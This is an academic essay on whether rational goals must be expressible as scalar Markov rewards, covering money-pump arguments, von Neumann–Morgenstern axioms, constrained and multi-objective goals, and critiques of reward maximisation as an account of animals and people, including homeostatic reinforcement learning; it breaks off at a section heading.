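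Transitivity rules out more than cycles of strict preference. Someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. Small payments can turn these preferences into a cycle. She prefers one lump to two lumps less a cent, because the cent is the only difference she notices. She prefers two lumps less a cent to three lumps less two cents for the same reason. If the extra sweetness is worth more than two cents to her, she also prefers three lumps less two cents to one lump, which completes the cycle. This argument works only if a single cent always breaks a tie.

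### Completeness

Thornley describes an agent that must choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. Yet it still has no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Utilities can't represent it, because if two options have equal utility, any improvement to one makes it better than the other.

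In the money pump against such an agent, which Thornley credits to Ruth Chang, the agent starts with the egg. It may swap the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It may then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back, since it doesn't prefer keeping the album. It would then have the egg it started with and one dollar less.

Unlike the professor, this agent could refuse either swap without going against its preferences. Gustafsson grants this but argues that the agent is still irrational, because it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. He reasons that if a sequence of choices is irrational but the preferences behind it are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. Neither choice seems irrational here, so he concludes that the preferences are irrational.

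Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has swapped the egg for the album, it then refuses to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It can still choose at the start whether to keep the egg or swap it for the album.

The policy never makes the agent act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X in order to choose later between Y and Z, and the policy then forbade Y because Y is worse than X. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X. But an agent that foresaw this choice would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z was no worse than X. So the agent cannot prefer Y to Z, and taking Z does not go against a strict preference.

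The disagreement is over an assumption that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which holds that the rational choice now depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley's policy violates this assumption, since the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar because of an egg it can no longer have. Gustafsson needs separability for his money-pump arguments, but Thornley sees no reason to expect advanced artificial agents to obey it.

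Critics have replied that the policy in effect closes the gap, because after giving up the egg, the agent acts exactly as if it preferred the album to the egg less a dollar. But an agent that began with the album, and never had the egg, could still choose either the album or the egg less a dollar, so no single ranking of the three options predicts its behaviour in both cases. Another suggestion is that such an agent behaves roughly as though it picked a utility function at random before the game and followed it throughout. It would keep the egg in some runs and swap it for the album in others, but it would never pay a dollar to get the egg back. Each run might look like reward maximisation, even though no single reward function explained them all.

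If Thornley is right about completeness, other axioms lose support too. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on complete preferences, though his pump against strict cycles, like the professor's, does not.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, give a different reason to doubt completeness. Some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. Their examples include happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They borrow Chang's point that a stick can only be greater than a billiard ball in some respect, such as mass or length. Anyone who writes a reward function has to put all such values on one scale. They recommend that researchers stay open to other ways of describing goals.

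A defender of completeness can also use Chang's example. The stick and the ball are easy to compare once someone needs a prop for a window, and a designer with a definite purpose may be able to rank options that seem incomparable in the abstract. The designer must decide what a robot will do when it can't both cook breakfast and walk the dog, though a forced choice need not reveal a preference. Bowling and colleagues note that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. By their own theorem, no Markov reward can express a goal under which some options are incomparable. Some designers may want such goals. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a sceptical discussion of Gustafsson's book, notes that several proposals for AI systems that don't resist shutdown rely on incomplete preferences.

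### Independence

Suppose an agent plays a game that begins with the toss of a fair coin. On tails it gets $100. On heads it chooses between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $160. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent prefers the gamble. Before the toss, it would rather plan to take the $100, because that plan guarantees $100 whichever way the coin lands. These preferences violate the independence axiom, which requires the agent to ignore the prize on tails because it is the same under both plans.

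Before the toss, an exploiter offers the agent $95 to give up the game. The agent foresees that it would gamble on heads, so the game gives it a 40% chance of $160, a 50% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of nothing. It prefers $95 for certain and accepts. If it had played and taken the safe prize on heads, it would have had $100 for certain. The agent has lost $5 because it can't rely on itself to carry out the plan it prefers. An agent that satisfies independence never faces this problem, since the choice it plans before the toss is the one it still prefers after heads.

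The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can be resolute. It forms the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently when facing the later choice afresh. A resolute agent refuses the $95, takes the safe prize on heads and gets its $100. This again breaks separability, because the agent's choice on heads depends partly on a tails branch that can no longer happen.

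Gustafsson holds that the problems with resolute choice become apparent once someone spells it out. He argues, for example, that no one chooses a whole sequence at once, so a rule that applies only to whole sequences can guide an agent only if it forbids a particular choice at a particular moment. A resolute agent can reply that the rule does forbid the gamble after heads, because of the earlier plan. The defender will ask why an agent that now prefers the gamble, and can lose nothing by abandoning the plan, should still follow it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar doubt about separability without concluding that cyclic preferences are acceptable, but the doubt extends to them too. A resolute professor could decide at the start to refuse every offer and would keep his post without paying, so anyone who relies on resolute choice to reject independence also weakens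 the pump for transitivity.

An example from the economist Mark Machina makes resolution look sensible. A mother has one treat to give to either her daughter or her son. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. Independence rules this out, because a mixture of two equally good options should be as good as either one. The daughter wins the toss, and the son points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat outright, so she should toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance. A defender of independence can say that losing a fair toss and being passed over are different outcomes for the son. If so, the mother breaks no axiom, but her utility function has to depend on how the treat was allocated as well as who got it.

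Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* sets out a general theory for agents like the one in the coin game. Expected-utility theory describes an agent by how much it values each outcome and how likely it thinks each one is. Buchak adds a function r that represents how much weight it gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. We list the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and write pᵢ for the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility of the lottery is

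u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that r(p) = p² and utility equals dollars.

| Lottery | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|
| $100 for certain | 100 |
| 80% chance of $160 | 0.64 × 160 = 102.4 |
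| The coin game, gambling on heads | 0.81 × 100 + 0.16 × 60 = 90.6 |

These are the preferences of the agent that took the $95. It values every dollar equally, so its caution doesn't come from the shape of its utility function. Buchak argues that rational agents can differ in this third element, just as they can in their utilities. Two people with the same desires and beliefs may reasonably differ over whether to secure a decent minimum or accept a worse one for a chance of something much better.

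Her agent still loses the $5 unless it is also resolute, and it will sometimes pay to avoid having a choice later. Its choices also depend on which gambles it evaluates together. If the agent played the coin game a thousand times and always gambled on heads, its average winnings would almost certainly be close to $114 a game. The risk-weighted value of the whole series would therefore be nearly $114 a game, well above the $100 of the safe plan, so the agent should gamble in a long series but not in a single game. To apply the theory, the agent must know what other risks it will face. Over a long enough series of independent risks, its choices may differ little from those of an expected-utility maximiser.

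Reinforcement-learning researchers often express caution more simply, by subtracting a penalty for variance from the average return. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the odds are even and the score is the mean minus k times the variance. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. The second policy scores higher for any k above 2. Following that policy requires remembering the first reward, so no Markov reward on the visible state makes it the only optimal policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state.

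That repair reproduces the best policy, but the variance penalty also breaks independence. With k = 3, the agent prefers 2 for certain to 1 for certain. Mixing each with an equal chance of 1 reverses the ranking, because the mixture of 2 and 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while 1 for certain scores 1. The agent would turn down a lottery that could leave it better off but never worse off. In the original example, it throws away a free reward whenever it has already been lucky. In Buchak's theory, raising one of the prizes in a lottery can never lower its risk-weighted value, so a critic of independence has a better option than a variance penalty.

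### Continuity and lexicographic goals

A lexicographic goal ranks its aims in strict order of priority, and the agent consults a lower aim only to break a tie on those above it, just as a dictionary uses the second letter to order words that share a first. Such a goal violates the continuity axiom, which requires that some chance of a better outcome make up for the remaining chance of a much worse one. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that agents who satisfy the other three vNM axioms still maximise expected utility in a broader sense. Each outcome has a list of utilities instead of one number, and the agent compares the averages in order of priority.

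Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply this to sequential decisions. They consider an outcome o† so unsafe that no benefit justifies any risk of it. Their "Safety First" axiom states that for any lotteries p and q over safe outcomes, and any ε above 0,

εo† + (1−ε)p ≺ q.

Suppose p is better than q. Continuity would require a probability α at which αp + (1−α)o† is exactly as good as q. But the mixture is worse than q for every α below 1, and when α is 1 it is p, which is better than q. No α makes the two equally good, so continuity fails.

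An agent of this kind needs two numbers to decide, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. In one illustration, it gives up a high reward when the route to it is riskier than the other, but goes for the reward from another starting point where both routes are equally risky.

They also assume memorylessness, with an exception for events that end an episode, after which the agent is indifferent between all futures. For two aims, the utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

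u₁(e·τ) = r₁(e) + a·u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = r₂(e) + b·u₁(τ) + c·u₂(τ)

where a, b and c may depend on e. If e doesn't end the episode, a and c are positive. The higher aim can affect the score for the lower one, but never the reverse. This is close to the equation in the Markov Reward Theorem, with two rewards in place of one, so giving up continuity need not mean giving up stepwise rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues find that the best policies for these goals keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary ones.

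Defenders of continuity doubt that anyone could follow a lexicographic goal in practice. In a realistic environment almost any two actions differ slightly in risk, so a robot that put safety strictly first would hardly ever consider anything else. It would choose a 0.1000% risk of disaster over a 0.1001% risk whatever the difference in reward.

Ignoring small differences in risk can create a cycle of preferences. Suppose three routes have risks of 0.100%, 0.108% and 0.116% and rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the robot disregards any difference in risk below 0.010 percentage points. It prefers the second route to the first, and the third to the second, because the rewards are higher. But it prefers the first to the third because the first is safer by 0.016 points, which is too large a difference to disregard.

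A large finite penalty often leads to the same choices as strict priority. If rewards lie between 0 and 100 and any two policies that differ in risk differ by at least 0.001, a penalty above 100,000 for the disaster makes the agent choose the safer policy. No finite penalty works in every environment, because the differences in risk can always be smaller. A lexicographic agent may be impractical, but even Gustafsson has no full money pump against it, so the case for calling it irrational is weaker than the case against agents that violate the other axioms.

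### Goals with constraints

Designers often want an agent to maximise one quantity while keeping another within limits. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent has several reward functions and must maximise the expected return on one while keeping the expected return on each of the others at or above a threshold. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) mentions a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus without sacrificing too much economic productivity.

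Szepesvári uses a two-state example to show why we can't in general combine the main reward and the constraint into a single reward. The main reward is output, and the constrained one is safety. An agent in the left state can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns +1 for output and −1 for safety. An agent in the right state must stay there and earns +1 on both. Only the immediate reward counts, and average safety must be at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4.

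- If it always moves right from the left, average safety is −3/4 + 1/4 = −1/2, which breaks the constraint.
- If it always stays on the left, average output is only 1/4.
- If it moves right from the left one time in three, average safety is exactly 0 and average output is 1/2.

The last policy is the best. We can try to merge the two scores into one, output + λ × safety. Moving right from the left then earns 1 − λ, and staying earns 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves, and if it is above 1, the agent always stays. If λ is exactly 1, every policy is equally good, including those that break the constraint. No value of λ makes the policy that moves one time in three the only optimal one.

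How the agent should act on the left also depends on how likely it was to start on the right. If it was equally likely to start on either side, it could always move. An agent that obeys the independence axiom cannot let a possibility that did not occur affect its choice in this way.

Bowling and colleagues give a worked example in terms of the axioms. An agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice, which produces four histories.

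| History | Main reward | Constrained reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent maximises the average main reward but prefers any lottery whose average constrained reward is at least 0 to any lottery that falls short. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. A meets the constraint, with an average of 0, and B does not, so the agent prefers A. If each is mixed with an equal chance of RR, both mixtures meet the constraint. The mixture with A has an average main reward of 0.25 and the mixture with B has 0.5, so the agent prefers the mixture with B. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

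The counterexample to continuity uses the same A, with B an even chance of LR or RR and C a history that breaks the constraint. Bowling and colleagues use RR for C, but RR satisfies the constraint under their own payoffs. The example works with LL instead. A is better than B, since both meet the constraint and A has the higher main reward, and B is better than LL. Any mixture of A with even a small chance of LL has a negative average constrained reward, so it is worse than B. Since A alone is better than B, no mixture of A and LL is exactly as good as B.

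Defenders of the axioms answer that such an agent has inconsistent plans. Suppose the agent gets RR if a coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, the agent chooses between LL and the first lottery, an even chance of RL or RR. Before the toss, it plans to take LL, since RR on tails will balance the average. Once the coin lands heads, LL alone would break the constraint, so the agent switches to the lottery. This is the same kind of reversal that cost the other agent $5.

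A limit on an average may also fail to capture what the designer cares about. It lets the agent cause harm in half of its runs if it is safer than necessary in the rest. If each harmful run matters in itself, a penalty for harm expresses this better and satisfies the axioms. If no benefit could justify any risk of harm, the goal is lexicographic. Averages do matter to someone who runs a thousand vehicles under a limit on their combined emissions, but the relevant outcome is then the fleet's total, and a utility function can penalise totals above the limit.

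### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligent agents need vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. David Silver and his co-authors had written that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", but Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise.

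Suppose a taxi has three driving styles, which score 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and 4 for each. Passengers want a tolerable amount of both, so the third is best. If we add the scores with a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on comfort, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so the third style never has the highest total, whatever the weights.

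This is an argument against weighted sums, but the two scores can be combined into a single number in other ways. If the utility of a journey is the lower of its two scores, the options are worth 0, 0 and 4, and the taxi makes the right choice. An agent that maximises the average of this utility satisfies all four vNM axioms. However, its reward may no longer be Markov, because over a journey of many steps the agent must keep running totals for speed and comfort to know which is lower.

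An agent that maximises a simple sum of objectives may still need memory if the objectives have different discount factors. Suppose two people's interests count equally today, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. After three steps their weights are 0.729 and 0.125, so the first person's interests count almost six times as much. To carry out its original plan, the agent must keep track of how much time has passed. If it resets the weights to equality at each step, it will abandon that plan.

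Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards, so methods for multiple rewards are more general. Bowling and colleagues agree that vector rewards can express more goals, but add that the extra goals break at least one axiom. When one option is faster and another more comfortable, the agent needs a rule for choosing between their lists of scores. A rule that satisfies the vNM axioms amounts to a utility function, and an agent whose rule doesn't satisfy them faces the objections to whichever axiom it breaks. Vamplew and colleagues write of maximising a utility that captures the desired trade-offs, and their clearest example of preferences that no single number can represent is a lexicographic order.

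Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument doesn't depend on the axioms. An agent that sees only the total reward learns nothing about how each objective contributed to it. If passengers start to care more about comfort, it has to learn again from new rewards. An agent that sees the separate scores can learn good policies for many trade-offs at once and switch between them immediately. Vamplew and colleagues expect preferences to change often over an agent's long working life. The agent could still rank its options by a single utility at any moment, while using the separate scores to prepare for a different utility.

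## The case that reward maximisation misdescribes living agents

Real animals and people may not maximise expected utility, even if a rational agent should. Critics who argue this usually target the bolder thesis of *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), that intelligence serves reward maximisation in both nature and machines.

Silver and colleagues' main example from nature is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep its hunger down, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal the nuts. Perception, planning, memory and social intelligence all serve this goal. They think this explains why an ability exists as well as what it does. For example, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten.

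Silver and colleagues concede that we can induce any behaviour by choosing a reward for it, but they claim that a simple reward in a rich environment produces abilities that nobody rewarded directly. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble might end up studying tides, quarrying stone and founding a corporation. The best evidence comes from games. The program AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a single reward at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The squirrel is only an illustration, and its reward could equally be survival time, freedom from pain or reproductive success. Silver and colleagues expect much the same abilities to develop under any of these. That supports reward maximisation as a way to build intelligence, but it leaves open which reward, if any, a real squirrel maximises.

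### The argument against

We can set out the objection in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Reward maximisation explains an animal's behaviour only if we can identify the reward without reading it off that behaviour.
2. Nothing outside the animal supplies a reward.
3. People and animals often fail to maximise the quantities we can measure from outside, such as money, food or offspring.
4. Nobody has found a single quantity inside the animal that all its behaviour serves to maximise.
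5. So reward maximisation does not explain how living agents behave. It is false if "reward" means something measurable, and otherwise it only redescribes what they do.

The requirement of independent identification is meant to exclude cases like a street lamp that "maximises" a reward for coming on at dusk. The other premises are factual claims, and different critics have focused on different ones.

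### Entrepreneurs and criminals

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that Silver and colleagues have revived two failed theories. One is *Homo economicus*, the wealth-seeking person of economic models. Glukhov traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who meant it to cover only what people do in pursuit of wealth. The other is behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an organism's history of reward and punishment. Its stimuli, responses and reinforcements correspond to the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning.

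Silver and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because the agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even the most radical behaviourists accepted inner states but treated them as secondary. The resemblance is real but proves little. According to the account Glukhov quotes, behaviourism declined because it tried to explain behaviour without inner mental activity, but a reinforcement learner may have an elaborate model of the world and plan with it.

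Glukhov's economic examples challenge reward maximisation more directly. The typical innovator can expect a negligible or slightly negative reward, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit, yet people keep founding companies. Crime persists even though, Glukhov says, a typical criminal earns less over a lifetime than other work would pay. If people maximised reward, they should choose the better-paid alternative.

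Both examples measure reward in money, but a low income need not mean a low reward. The founder may enjoy independence or overestimate the chance of success. The criminal may care little about the future. Suppose a theft brings a reward of 10 at once and a reward of −3 in each of the next ten years. Without discounting, the total is −20. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the total is about −13. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is about +7, so someone who discounts that steeply maximises reward by stealing.

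Glukhov foresees this kind of answer. He writes that we can add "calling" and "personal fulfillment" to the entrepreneur's reward, but the reward must then include all the complexity of the entrepreneur's surroundings, and it becomes impossible to say what entrepreneurs maximise or how they know that they are maximising it. This is a fair complaint against anyone who picks the reward after seeing the choice, but it doesn't show that entrepreneurs maximise nothing. A proper test would involve estimating a person's discount factor and taste for independence from other choices, and then predicting whether that person would start a company. Glukhov reports no such test and gives no figures for the earnings of innovators or criminals.

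He also argues that a maximiser would have to compute the reward of a career in advance or else learn it by repetition. The first requirement is too strong, since a reinforcement learner only needs to receive rewards, not to know the formula behind them. Learning by repetition is a harder problem, because few people start enough companies to separate skill from luck. Silver and colleagues would appeal to generalisation, as when a fruit-eating animal meets a new tree every day and draws on its experience of other trees. Some knowledge must also be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to flee a lion before it has learned anything. It is unclear whether either helps with a decision that a person makes once in a lifetime. Glukhov thinks that people rely on rules of thumb, customs and commitments in such cases, and that they often keep a commitment, such as a marriage or a friendship, even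 when doing so seems to go against reward.

### The reward paradox

Juechems and Summerfield begin *Where does value come from?* with the way psychologists study reward. The experimenter chooses juice as the reward and keeps a monkey short of water so that it will press a button for a measured amount. Similarly, a program that learns a video game receives its reward, the change in score, as a number through a dedicated input.

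Reinforcement learning treats reward as an input from the environment, but in nature the agent must infer it. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox. A squirrel, for example, smells and tastes a nut through the same senses it uses for everything else, and must work out internally how good the nut is.

The paradox is a gap in an explanation, not a contradiction. It doesn't refute Sutton's hypothesis, since an animal that works out reward from its own observations has what Bowling and colleagues call a subjective goal. It is a stronger objection to the claim that reward explains behaviour. If the squirrel's brain constructs the reward, much of the explanation for the squirrel's motives lies in how the brain constructs it.

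The construction also varies with the animal's state. A hamburger is worth more to someone who is hungry than to someone who is full. Silver and colleagues can accommodate this because they define the agent as only the decision-making part of the animal and count the body as environment, so hunger is an external condition like the weather. Juechems and Summerfield find this hard to extend to moods and moral attitudes, since the same hamburger is worth less to someone nervous about an exam or to a committed vegetarian. A defender could define the agent even more narrowly, so that the vegetarian's convictions also count as environment. This is mathematically permissible, but it reduces the agent to a bare maximiser and assigns almost everything that explains the choice to the environment.

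Another mismatch is what happens to a reward after the agent gets it. Points in a video game usually vanish once the learning program has registered them, but animals store food as fat and people save their wages, and these stores change what they need next. A monkey that has drunk enough juice stops working for it, and the researcher typically ends the session. The experiment therefore leaves out a change in value that a theory of natural behaviour ought to explain. Recording the monkey's thirst in the state would repair the formalism, just as recording the number of cups did for the coffee drinker, but we would still need to know why the reward depends on thirst as it does.

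Juechems and Summerfield prefer to treat value as progress towards internal goals. This leaves the origin of those goals to be explained, and they admit that they do not know how people arrive at goals such as climbing a mountain or becoming a lawyer.

### Wanting and doing

A related objection is that people are too irrational for the theory. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that human choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate still wanted to win, and a reward of +1 for winning expresses that goal correctly however badly the player plays.

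This defends Sutton's earlier hypothesis but does little to defend the thesis of Silver and colleagues, which is about the behaviour and abilities of real creatures. Bowling and colleagues say that their concern is with Sutton's hypothesis.

Their theorem also depends on the assumption that all goals can be rationally expressed, which is part of what the critics dispute. If a founder misjudged the odds, the mistake is in how she pursues her goal, and the reply succeeds. If she understands the odds and stands by preferences that violate independence, the goal itself conflicts with the axioms, and no reward function represents it. We need evidence about her goals besides the disputed choice to tell these cases apart, such as whether she changes her mind when someone explains the violation. We can't use this test on animals such as squirrels, because we can't explain the violation to them.

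### Rewards that evolution could have chosen

The second reply accepts that no reward comes from outside. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, divide the learner's environment into the outside world and an internal part, which includes the dopamine system and generates every reward signal. Evolution built this internal part, so to find the origin of reward we should look at what helped ancestors reproduce.

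They make the idea precise by separating reward from fitness. Reward guides an agent's learning from moment to moment, while fitness scores its whole life. Let h be the history of an agent that learns from reward function r in a randomly drawn environment, and let F(h) be its fitness. The optimal reward function is then

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)].

It might seem that the best reward must be fitness itself. Singh and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that moved around a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which an agent was not hungry added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The agents learned by Q-learning over lives of 75,000 steps, and the researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave these rewards:

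| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the first row mattered most. It penalises thirst by 0.04, although thirst does not directly affect fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had such a penalty, and fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Other functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents did not eat often enough.

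In another simulation the food was in boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of an agent's life. The best reward function made opening a box mildly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward practised on empty boxes and could get the food as soon as it appeared, whereas agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

The gap was widest in a foraging task from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm, which was visible only when the bird reached it. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared in a different corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

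| What earned reward | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, with a larger weight on actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

The bird planned with a model that wrongly expected worms where it had found them before. When only eating earned reward, it got stuck. The reward for neglected actions kept it searching, which made up for the faulty model. Singh and colleagues attribute such gains to the agents' limits, such as short lives or an incomplete view of their surroundings. With enough time, a stable environment and a suitable learning method, a reward for fitness alone would lead to the fittest behaviour. They cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that a creature that understood the world perfectly would do best to care only about its number of descendants, while one that understands less does better if it also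 values eating and sex.

Given these results, an animal's failure to maximise a measurable quantity such as food is weaker evidence that it does not maximise reward. The animal may be maximising an evolved reward that differs from both food and fitness. Rhesus monkeys will work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any outside reward, and Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution made such manipulation rewarding because it taught useful skills.

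However, the simulated agents maximised reward because the researchers built them to. The experiments compared different reward functions but did not compare reward maximisers with creatures that run on reflexes, habits or rules of thumb. The search was also unlike natural selection, since Singh and colleagues tried thousands of candidates and kept the best. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer by simulating births and deaths, although its agents were also reinforcement learners from the start. In its simulations, too much food stopped rewards from evolving, and scarcer food or periodic changes in the food's location led to smaller rewards for movement.

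An evolutionary origin doesn't specify what the reward is, either. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes this point about theories that derive reward from setpoints, the levels of quantities such as body temperature that an organism defends. Those theories rely on evolution to explain the setpoints, so a formal account of goals would also need a formal account of evolution. Juechems and Summerfield accept that evolution supplied dedicated mechanisms for needs such as hunger and fatigue, but doubt that inherited mechanisms alone can explain the value people place on more complex things.

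### The questions of fact

The objection stands or falls with the answers to five questions.

- Do people's choices fit a stable utility function, and if not, do people correct themselves once they understand the violation? Violations that people correct are failures of pursuit, which Bowling and colleagues' reply covers.
- Do other animals choose consistently when the experimenter has fixed in advance what counts as the same outcome? Their violations would be harder to blame on misunderstood instructions.
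- Does natural selection favour creatures that maximise expected utility? Simulations in which every agent is already a reward maximiser cannot answer this.
- Does the brain compare unlike options, such as food and drink, on a single scale? If it does, the reward that critics call missing may be something we can record.
- Is an outcome rewarding because it meets a bodily need? If so, we could predict an animal's rewards from its physiology before watching it choose.

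## The case that motivation serves bodily needs

In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the American psychologist Clark Hull built a general theory of motivation on bodily needs. In Hull's theory, an animal has a need when some internal quantity, such as the amount of water in its body, differs from the level its body requires. The need produces a drive, which makes the animal act, and the animal tends to repeat whatever it did just before the drive fell. A thirsty rat that gets water by pressing a lever will press it again because the water reduced its thirst.

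Drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but critics found several things it could not explain. Animals often eat, drink or shiver before they have any deficit. People work for money, which reduces no bodily drive by itself. Saccharin is rewarding despite meeting no bodily need. Food delivered straight into a vein is not rewarding, even though it nourishes the animal. An animal also cannot learn from a shortage of glucose alone which actions will lead to food.

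### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived Hull's idea by combining it with reinforcement learning. Hull's idea defines the reward, and reinforcement learning explains how the animal learns which actions lead to it. They had outlined the theory in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011).

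The theory treats the animal's internal state as a point H = (h₁, h₂, …) in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as temperature, glucose or water. Another point, H*, contains the setpoints. The drive measures how far apart the two points are:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

If m and n are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. Other exponents make large deviations count for more or less than they would on a ruler. When an outcome changes the internal state from H to H + K, its reward is the fall in drive:

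r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

Consider a single variable, energy, with a setpoint of 100. If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is (100 − h)². A meal of 20 units then has these effects:

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1600 | 400 | 1200 |
| 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The meal is three times as rewarding at 60 as at 80, and at 100 it is a punishment.

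Digestion can take hours, too long for an animal to learn from it which action earned the food. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the animal estimates from taste and smell what the food will do to its internal state, and is rewarded at once according to that estimate. Food infused into a vein is not tasted, so the animal estimates its effect as zero. Saccharin tastes as though it contained calories, so the animal overestimates its effect. Money acquires value like any other predictor of reward in reinforcement learning, because it leads to things that reduce drive.

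### Why maximising reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an agent with this reward maximises its discounted return exactly when it minimises its discounted deviation from the setpoint. Write Dₜ for the drive at step t, so that the reward at that step is Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. The return is

Σγᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = (D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …) − (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

Every drive after the first appears in both brackets. D₁ has a weight of γ in the first and 1 in the second, which leaves −(1 − γ). D₂ has weights of γ² and γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)γ. Collecting the terms gives

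Σγᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, its drive at the start. The last bracket is the discounted sum of all later deviations, and 1 − γ is positive if γ is below 1. The policy with the largest return therefore has the smallest discounted sum. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for finite paths that end at the setpoint. The version above covers an infinite series, provided the drive has an upper limit.

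If γ is 1, the deviations drop out of the equation, and the total reward over any finite period is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between. Suppose an animal with an energy level of 60 can reach 100 by either of two routes.

| Energy levels | Rewards | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 100, 100 | 1200, 400, 0 | 1600 | 1560 |
| 60, 40, 80, 100 | −2000, 3200, 400 | 1600 | 1204 |

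Discounting gives the animal a reason not to starve itself before eating, because the punishment of starving comes sooner than the relief and so counts for more. Without discounting, the relief would fully offset the punishment.

Keramati and Gutkin offered this to explain why animals discount the future. A reviewer, whose comments appear with the paper, objected that the problem arises only within their formalism. An animal whose temperature reaches 45°C cannot return to 37°C to collect the reward, and the reviewer thought the unpredictability of the future explained discounting better. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation. The objection is sound, because the need for discounting comes from rewarding the agent for *changes* in drive. An agent that instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would try to stay near the setpoint throughout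 a finite life, even with γ = 1.

### What the shape of the drive predicts

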